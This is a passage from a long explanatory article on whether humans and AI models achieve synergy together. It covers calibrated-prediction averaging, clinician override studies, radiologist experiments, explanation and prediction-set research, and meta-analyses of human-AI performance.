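The following 24 scans, constructed by the method of their proof, show how averaging can fail.

| Number of scans | Radiologist's chance of disease | Model's chance of disease | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 55% | Healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Disease |
| 7 | 100% | 70% | 85% | Disease |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 55% | Healthy |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Disease |
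| 7 | 70% | 100% | 85% | Disease |

The radiologist and the model are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the radiologist gives a 70% chance of disease to ten scans, and seven of them show disease. She and the model each get 19 of the 24 scans right. Averaging their probabilities gets only 18 right, because the average is 55%, a prediction of disease, on all six scans where one gives 40% and the other gives 70%. Following the more confident of the two gives the same result.

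A calibrated prediction of 70% is right for seven in ten of all the scans that receive it, but it can be wrong for every scan where the other party predicts 40%. A hospital with records of both predictions and the true diagnosis would see that this combination always means "healthy", and could get all 24 right.

If a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, no other information can change the answer. A rule can therefore safely follow that party in those cases and let the other party decide the rest. Following a party that is less than certain, even at 95%, isn't guaranteed to be safe.

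The theorem shows that averaging can fail even when both parties are calibrated, not that it usually does. It applies to the share of right answers. Under squared error, the average of two probabilities is never worse than the worse of the two. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two classes. A formula can avoid the theorem's limit if the two parties' mistakes are independent, as Kerrigan and colleagues assume, or if it learns from joint data, as logistic regression does.

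### Four attempts to combine guesses of age

Learning from joint data doesn't guarantee success either. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked online participants to guess people's ages from photographs with the help of a model. The researchers then trained two kinds of formula, logistic regression and a decision tree, to predict the true age from the participant's guess and the model's. A decision tree applies if-then rules, such as trusting the model when both guesses are above a certain age. The table gives the average error in years for four groups, who saw the model's guess in different ways.

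| What participants saw | Person with the model's help | Model alone | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's guess | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| The guess and the parts of the image behind it | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| The guess, from a fallible teammate called Pat | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| A range of likely ages | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 6.0 |

The decision tree beat both the person and the model in three groups, but was worse than both in the group with Pat. Logistic regression was worse than both in the group that saw a range, where the tree did best. The differences between the four displays don't obviously explain these reversals. They may be largely due to chance, because each group made only about 830 guesses, which were divided between training and testing. Someone who tried only one formula on one group could have concluded either that combining predictions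 helps or that it hurts, depending on the formula and group they chose.

The participants had also seen the model's guess before giving their own, so the formulas partly combined the model's prediction with itself. The results don't show how well fusion would work with independent guesses.

### Collecting joint data and keeping it current

To fit a formula and check that it works, a hospital needs the radiologist's answer, the model's probabilities and the correct answer for the same scans. The radiologist should give her answer, and preferably her confidence, before she sees the model's output. A hospital can fit Kerrigan and colleagues' formula without these joint records, using one set of scans to estimate her confusion matrix and another to calibrate the model, but it needs joint records to check whether the formula's independence assumption holds.

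The true answers also have to come from a source that doesn't depend on either prediction. If only patients flagged by the radiologist or the model get a biopsy, the records will contain none of the cancers that both missed, and the two will seem to share fewer mistakes than they do. Kerrigan and colleagues offer a version of their method that needs no true answers and learns instead from the pattern of agreement between the human and the model. It requires more human answers, and because it assumes that the two make errors independently, it can treat a shared error as a correct answer.

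Data that pair human and model predictions describe one model and one group of people. Retraining the model can change its mistakes, its confidence or both, so the old weights for combining the two predictions may no longer suit it. New instructions can also change a model's mistakes. Byun and Wilder found that telling language models to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation between the models' errors and people's, though it didn't consistently eliminate it.

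A hospital that has kept its old scans can run a new model on them and refit the formula with the radiologists' original answers and the known diagnoses, so the radiologists don't have to read more scans. This works only if the new model wasn't trained on the same scans.

Changes in the people take more work to track because measuring them requires new human judgments. New staff make different mistakes, and radiologists who work with a model for years may learn to interpret scans in similar ways to the model, which would make their errors more correlated with its errors. If radiologists now see the model's output on every scan, the hospital has to have them read some scans without it.

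## When a person makes the final decision

Hospitals usually show a model's output to a doctor and let her decide, rather than combining their predictions with a formula. The AI tools that US regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than work autonomously, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). Whether this arrangement achieves synergy depends on how well the doctor judges when to follow the model.

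### Counting overrides and switches

Suppose a radiologist gives a yes-or-no answer, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. If her first answer differs from the AI's, exactly one of them is right. She can override the AI by keeping her own answer, or switch to the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues sort cases by whether the first judgment, the AI and the final decision were right, which gives eight possible patterns. The table shows how often each occurred in their knee MRI study.

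| First judgment | AI | Final decision | What the radiologist did | Number of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that both gave | 947 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer that both gave | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right override | 202 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong override | 238 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right switch | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong switch | 21 |
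| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected a wrong answer that both gave | 1 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Spoiled a right answer that both gave | 11 |

Campagner and colleagues first consider a radiologist who keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. They prove that she achieves synergy exactly when she is right more often than wrong both when she overrides the AI and when she switches to its answer.

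A person's final decisions differ from the AI's answers only where she overrode it. Each right override puts her one correct answer ahead of the AI and each wrong override puts her one behind, so she beats the AI only if more of her overrides are right than wrong. Likewise, her final decisions differ from her own first answers only where she switched, so she improves on those answers only if more of her switches are right than wrong.

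People sometimes change an answer even when the AI agrees with it, perhaps because they look at the scan again. This affects both comparisons equally. Let *D* be the number of right shared answers she spoils minus the number of wrong ones she corrects. Synergy then occurs exactly when

right overrides − wrong overrides > *D*, and

right switches − wrong switches > *D*.

In the knee MRI study, *D* was 11 − 1 = 10. The radiologists made 36 more wrong overrides than right ones, so they finished 36 + 10 = 46 correct answers behind the AI. They made 25 more right switches than wrong ones, so they finished 25 − 10 = 15 correct answers ahead of their own first judgments. Out of 1,548 judgments, these gaps are about three percentage points and one percentage point, respectively.

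The radiologist, the AI or both were right in 1,465 of these cases, so someone who always picked the correct answer when they disagreed would have scored 95%. The radiologists scored far lower because they could hardly tell when to override the AI. They were right in 44% of all disagreements with it, and in 46% of the disagreements where they kept their own answer. If they had chosen at random which disagreements to override it in, they would have done almost as well.

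### Seven clinical studies

The next table gives the results of all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed. The last three columns, calculated from their counts, show how often the clinicians' first answers were right when they disagreed with the AI, and how many of their overrides and switches were right.

| Task | AI | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Clinician right in disagreements | Overrides that were right | Switches that were right |
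|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% | 69% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding in the bowel | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% | 83% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% | 75% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
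| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 79% | 60% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 83% | 88% |

The last three studies achieved synergy, and they were the only ones in which most overrides were right. Most switches were right in every study. The small-bowel study came close to synergy, with 336 right overrides and 350 wrong ones. Out of 4,480 answers, its final decisions had only 21 fewer correct than the AI did.

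In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips. Their initial diagnosis was right in 58% of their disagreements with the AI, but in 79% of the cases where they overrode it, so they were good at recognizing when to keep their own answer. As a result, using the AI raised their accuracy by three percentage points, even though it was less accurate than they were.

They also changed 418 answers that the AI had agreed with, which corrected 245 wrong answers and made 173 right ones wrong. A rule against such changes would have left them with 72 fewer correct answers. In the spinal X-ray study, the same rule would have added six correct answers, because the orthopedists corrected 10 answers that the AI had agreed with but made 16 others wrong. That study's large gain comes from only 288 judgments, so it is less certain than the colorectal result.

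The colitis study shows that people can achieve synergy even if they reject most of the good advice they get. When the clinicians' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own 345 times and switched only 174 times. They still beat the AI because 494 of their overrides were right. They also improved slightly on their own first judgments.

Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI prevents synergy because people fail to correct its mistakes. They also warn that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much. But in the four studies without synergy, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, so they can't have relied on the AI too much overall. They would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

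A simpler explanation for the trap is that when the AI is more accurate than the clinician, it must be right in most of their disagreements, so a clinician who overrides it without knowing which of them is right will usually be wrong. The better the AI is, the more selective she has to be about when to override it, and the clinicians in these four studies were only slightly selective.

Clinicians achieved synergy in both studies that used a real AI and in one of the five that used a simulated AI. If researchers choose which of a simulated AI's answers are wrong, clinicians may have fewer clues for spotting its mistakes than they would with a real AI. But the real AIs were also less accurate than the clinicians, which made clinicians more likely to be right when they overrode the AI. These studies can't separate the two explanations. Three of the five simulated-AI studies also came from the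 same endoscopy project, so they aren't fully independent.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues examined how radiologists use an AI's probabilities and whether radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the AI's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's history, and with all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

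The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. For each, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

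The researchers divided the radiologists into three groups:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, with 15 different patients in each condition.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Radiologists in the second and third groups assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, so each radiologist's two estimates for a patient could be compared. Before starting, everyone received instructions, a video, figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example patients with the AI's predictions. They also had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

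Five experienced chest radiologists read every X-ray along with the patient's history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the radiologists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. This standard could be wrong, but the results were similar when the researchers defined it in other ways or left out the doubtful cases.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that made the best use of both the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own estimates had an AUC of 0.88, so combining them could do better than the AI alone.

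Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%. The history may look slightly more useful than it is, because the five experts who set the standard had also seen it.

The AI's predictions had no effect on average because gains and losses cancelled out. They improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt it when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure without the AI, and hurt the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. 48% of radiologists did better with the AI.

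### How the radiologists misused the predictions

Agarwal and colleagues attribute these results to two mistakes. To measure the mistakes, they convert each estimate to log odds, so that independent pieces of evidence can be added. In their best-fitting model, radiologists give their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of only 0.26. Both weights would be 1 if the evidence were independent and the radiologists used it perfectly. The weight on the AI is similar to the 28% that Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers.

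The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. This correlation neglect, described earlier, can make someone move her estimate in the wrong direction.

Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 50% chance, while the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is higher than the usual 10%, the AI's prediction looks like evidence that the finding is present. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, to about 59% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found. But the AI's prediction may be a lower estimate based on the same shadow, which would be a reason for her to go below 50%.

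When the AI predicted a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher estimates on average with the AI than without it, although the best use of its predictions would have lowered their estimates.

The researchers grouped the judgments by how someone who ignored the shared evidence would respond to the AI, then measured how the radiologists' errors actually changed. Error is the distance between an estimated probability and the correct answer, which is coded as 0 or 1. The average error in the experiment was 0.22.

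| Expected response when ignoring shared evidence | Share of judgments | Actual change in error with the AI | Change with the best use of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but no further than it should be | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes nearly cancel out when weighted by the number of judgments. The best use of the AI would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

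The AI didn't save time either. Radiologists took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and seeing the AI's predictions made them about 4% slower. A hospital that showed radiologists the predictions would therefore pay for slightly more of their time without getting more accurate diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to use the predictions better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

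The problem wasn't a lack of effort or trust. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results, and in a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. But the experiment tested an older algorithm that most of the radiologists were probably using for the first time. A more accurate algorithm or longer experience might change how well they use AI.

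### Whether explanations help

An explanation might help a radiologist notice when the AI is wrong, so that she makes more correct overrides and fewer incorrect ones. But it might just persuade her to follow the AI more often. If the AI is usually right, that still increases her accuracy, but it can't raise it above the accuracy of the AI alone. Synergy requires her to get better at telling the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice.

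Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments with 1,626 online workers to see whether explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. In earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations, the AI was usually much more accurate than people and would have done better alone than with a person. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants.

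The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the AI's answer.

Showing people the AI's answer and confidence was enough for synergy on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people with the AI scored 89%. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they scored 88%, which was not a significant change. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and they could earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they couldn't reach by copying the AI. The feedback and the bonus may both have encouraged them to look for the AI's mistakes.

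Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law school questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. This didn't happen with book reviews, perhaps because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes there.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining only the AI's top answer when it was confident, and its top two answers when it was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They needed to know the right answer as well as when to doubt the AI. Explanations written by a person were not significantly better either.

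An experiment with a language model, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), found the same tendency to follow advice more often. In it, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. All of them saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right in 75% of the cases. Some also saw an explanation, and some saw separate assessments from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications.

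| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice with separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |
| AI alone | – | – | 75.0% |

Accuracy rose because people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Across all the groups, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of judgments and wrong advice in 9.7%, so rejecting advice was more than twice as likely to cause a mistake as to prevent one. People also followed the AI more when they could see that its two separate assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen cars for which this agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

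Explanations alone had a somewhat better effect, helping people accept right advice without significantly reducing how often they rejected wrong advice. But there was no sign that they made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

Experts can gain more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

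The step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help, and by 7.2 points compared with the diagnosis alone. The list did not significantly improve accuracy. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still followed that diagnosis at least 63% of the time, perhaps because five options made the list seem complete.

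Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find the model's mistakes, but it did so only compared with the list, not with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, and those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time. The first group did better because it followed right diagnoses more often. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%, but the benefit to radiologists remained after a statistical adjustment for this. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so even the best explanation produced augmentation without synergy.

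Explanations modeled on how specialists reason have also shown some benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they cleared) rose from 79.9% with the predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, but 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

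### Asking for the person's judgment first

Another remedy is to make the person commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. She then has to examine the case herself instead of simply accepting the AI's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a research overview, reports that this can reduce excessive reliance on AI.

Asking people for their own judgment first doesn't necessarily produce synergy. Clinicians did this in all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, but there was no synergy in four of them. In those four, the clinicians rejected too much good advice. Asking for a first judgment could make this worse if people become reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given.

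In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first. The 70 clinicians and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. These results don't support having clinicians go first.

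Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which computer suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming their first hypotheses, but had little effect afterward. An early suggestion can include a disease the doctor would not otherwise have considered. The best time to show a suggestion may therefore depend on whether doctors are more likely to overlook the right diagnosis or to accept a wrong suggestion.

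Recording doctors' first judgments is still valuable because it lets a hospital count how often they are right or wrong when they override the AI or switch to its answer. These counts show whether doctors follow the AI too little or too much. If most overrides are wrong, the hospital could instead combine the doctors' and the AI's judgments with a formula, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends over showing people the AI's advice.

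### Limiting the person's options

When there are many possible answers, the AI can narrow them down and leave the final choice to the person, but people may still rely too much on the AI's top answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions where the model was right, but had no significant effect on the other 76. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

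A stricter approach is to require the person to choose from a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers. Developers usually build these sets with conformal prediction. They test the model on past cases with known answers and set a threshold for how plausible an answer must be to stay on the list. They can choose the threshold so that the list contains the right answer in, say, 95% of new cases, provided those cases resemble the past ones. The list is longer when the model is less confident.

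Requiring a person to choose from the AI's set of answers reduces the number of decisions about whether to trust the AI, because the person can't override it with an answer outside the set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment by Straitouri and colleagues that compared this rule with one that also let people choose answers outside the set. People did worse under the second rule. They sometimes found the right answer when it was missing from the set, but more often they got a case wrong even though the set contained the right answer.

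The rule limits the person's accuracy because she can't choose the right answer when the set omits it. If the sets contain it 95% of the time, her accuracy can't exceed 95%. The best set also depends on which answers she tends to confuse, as well as those to which the model assigns a high probability.

De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. Suppose these are diseases A, B and C, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the patient has A, the doctor picks one of the three at random. When the patient has B or C, the doctor is right 60% of the time and picks A the other 40%.

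| Options the doctor may choose from | Her accuracy |
|---|---|
| A only | 40% |
| A or B | 41% |
| A, B or C | 49% |
| B or C | 60% |

The best set leaves out A, the most likely disease. The doctor will then be wrong about every patient who has A, but right about every patient who has B or C. Conformal prediction normally adds answers in order of probability, so it would never produce this set.

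De Toni and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find the best set in every situation unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They propose a faster method that builds sets one answer at a time, using the model's probabilities and a record of how often the person confuses each pair of answers. In simulations with invented and real human predictions, it found sets close to the best possible and led to higher accuracy than conformal prediction. In these simulations, they assume that removing an answer doesn't otherwise change how the person chooses among the rest. A hospital would need to test this assumption with its own doctors.

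Prediction sets can't help a person make a yes-or-no decision. A set with both answers gives her no new information. When the set has only one answer, the model has already made the decision, so a hospital, for example, could save a doctor's time by not sending her the case.

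## What experiments find on average

Clinicians achieved synergy in three of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed. Mixed results like these are typical, so researchers have pooled many experiments to find out what usually happens when a person works with a model.

### The 2024 review

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their conditions. A paper had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. It also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work these out. The 74 papers described 106 experiments. Many tested several conditions, such as advice with and without an explanation, so the review covers 370 effects.

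The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

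On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with an AI would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

The combinations also scored slightly higher than the AI alone on average (0.30), though this difference was not significant. Combinations can be ahead of both people and AI on average and still show negative synergy because the better party changes from one experiment to another. Suppose people score 70% and the AI 80% on one task, the scores are reversed on another, and the combination scores 78% on both. The combination is then three points ahead of each party's average of 75%, but two points behind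 the better party on each task.

| Effects in the 2024 review | Number | Augmentation (*g*) | Synergy (*g*) | 95% confidence interval for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

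In a creation task, people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average for these tasks was positive but not significantly different from zero. It was significantly higher than the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can fill in, while in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision.

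Predictions count as decision tasks, so the less favorable average applies to them. Among decision tasks, average synergy was lowest when people had to give a number (−0.81 across 24 effects). Averaging two estimates can cancel out some of their errors, but people who adjust their own estimate after seeing the AI's don't necessarily get that benefit.

The results depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, augmentation was highest and synergy lowest. Judging by these two figures, people seem to have closed a little more than half of the gap between themselves and the AI. A company that reports only how much its AI improved people's work may therefore report its largest gains on tasks where it would do better to use the AI alone.

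The experiment with fake hotel reviews and birds, described earlier, shows the same pattern within one study. Cabrera, Perer and Hong used the same interface and participant pool and an equally accurate AI for both tasks, but found synergy only on the bird task, where people alone were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

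Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to synergy. Expertise also made no significant difference, with average synergy at −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

### An update by AI agents

Nearly all the AI systems in the 2024 review were older kinds. In *AutoAnalysis*, released in October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the review for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. Augmentation averaged 0.53, close to the earlier figure, and synergy averaged −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

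The estimate of synergy comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation. Papers no longer had to test the AI alone to qualify, and only these 54 experiments, which supplied 171 of the 1,955 effects, did so. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, synergy rose to −0.20, still significantly below zero. The 54 experiments may also differ from the rest, since researchers might, for instance, be more likely to test an AI alone if they already suspect that it can do the job.

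In the 2024 review, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. The trend did not continue in the update, although the update covers different tasks as well as newer AI.

Augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. The 2024 review also found positive average synergy (0.22) when the division of labor was fixed, but that estimate came from only four effects in three experiments, and its confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In one of the three, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the AI with their corrections 93%. In another, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but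 worse than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.8).

AI agents did most of the work for the update. The researchers first assembled 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Whenever the agents accepted a paper, they looked up every paper it cited or that cited it, and they eventually collected 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers, and extracted the scores, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The agents repeat this cycle on a schedule, so the averages change as new studies appear.

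The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, check separate samples of 30. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts. The full-text disagreements arose because it couldn't open the papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

These checks would probably have revealed a high error rate, but they could easily miss a lower one. Even if a sample of 30 papers contains no mistakes, nearly 10% of all the papers could still have one. The agents also rejected about 13,000 records based on their abstracts. If they were wrong about 1% of these, they missed about 130 papers that deserved a full reading, and a sample of 30 would probably not have revealed this. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks as a sanity check and call for larger, independent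 ones.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave participants outcome feedback, which means telling them the right answer after they had decided.

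The reanalysis compared studies with and without feedback, and then made the same comparison among only the studies in which the AI explained its advice. The table gives a 95% credible interval for each average, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions in the experiment | Average synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
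| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI explained its advice, synergy was 0.60 higher in studies with feedback than in those without, but the interval for this difference runs from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. The evidence that explanations without feedback go with negative synergy is fairly strong, but the evidence that explanations and feedback together produce positive synergy is weaker, because it comes from only 24 effects and the interval includes zero.

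No study in the review varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the ten studies might explain their better results. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews and law school questions, the AI was also about as accurate as the participants, which makes synergy easier. Berger and colleagues added the other study features from the 2024 review to their analysis one at a time, and the association between feedback and better results kept the same direction. This makes it less likely that a single one of those features explains the association, but it doesn't rule out a combination of them.

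They also examined three studies that had published every individual decision. People learned to follow a more accurate AI more closely when they had useful clues about its reliability. That would help them fall less far short of the AI, but to beat it, they would also have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

A radiologist may get little of this kind of feedback at work. Biopsy results can arrive weeks after she reads a scan, and patients she clears may never have a biopsy. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot cannot provide the feedback either, because its answers can also be wrong.

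### Problems with the comparison

The baseline in pooled estimates of synergy also tends to be too high. Researchers don't know whether the human or the model is really better, so they compare the combination with whichever scored higher in the experiment. That score is partly luck, and *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the highest of several measured averages tends to overestimate the highest true average. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that the error is largest when the true averages are close together.

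For example, suppose people, the AI and the combination would all score 80% in the long run, so the true synergy is zero. An experiment tests 40 people alone, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, while the AI scores exactly 80%. The combination has to beat the higher of the people's average and the AI's score, which is 82% if the people happen to average 82%, but still 80% if they average 78%. Over many experiments, the score to beat averages about 80.6%, so the combination seems to fall short by 0.6 points, a *g* of about −0.06. With only ten people, the bias would be about −0.13.

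This bias could explain part of the average of −0.23, but probably not most of it. The bias almost disappears when one party performs far better than the other, yet the losses were largest when the AI alone outperformed the human alone.

Averaging over people can have the opposite effect and make synergy appear where no individual achieves it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) explains how. Suppose half of a hospital's radiologists are right on 90% of scans and half on 70%, while a model is right on 85%. If the weaker radiologists copy the model and the stronger ones ignore it, the radiologists with the model average 87.5%. This counts as synergy because it beats both the model and the radiologists' own average of 80%, but no radiologist has beaten both the model and her own unaided accuracy. The hospital could get the same accuracy by giving the weaker radiologists' scans to the model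 alone, which would halve the number of scans radiologists have to read.

The same paper reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants decided how much stock to order, with advice from a standard formula and sometimes also from a language model. People with the language model averaged 0.534, on a scale where 1 is a very optimistic upper limit on profit. The better of the two alternatives, people without the model and the model without people, averaged 0.484. The researchers also estimated how much individuals gained over the better of themselves and the model, each working without the other, and found a clear gain in only one of the three games.

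A result can also depend on which cases the researchers chose. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments in the 2024 review used as few as 15 images, and their method accounts for variation between participants but not between cases. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalyzed the data of Bansal and colleagues to test whether the synergy on each of the three tasks would hold for new questions of the same kind. It did for the two kinds of product review, but not for the law school questions.

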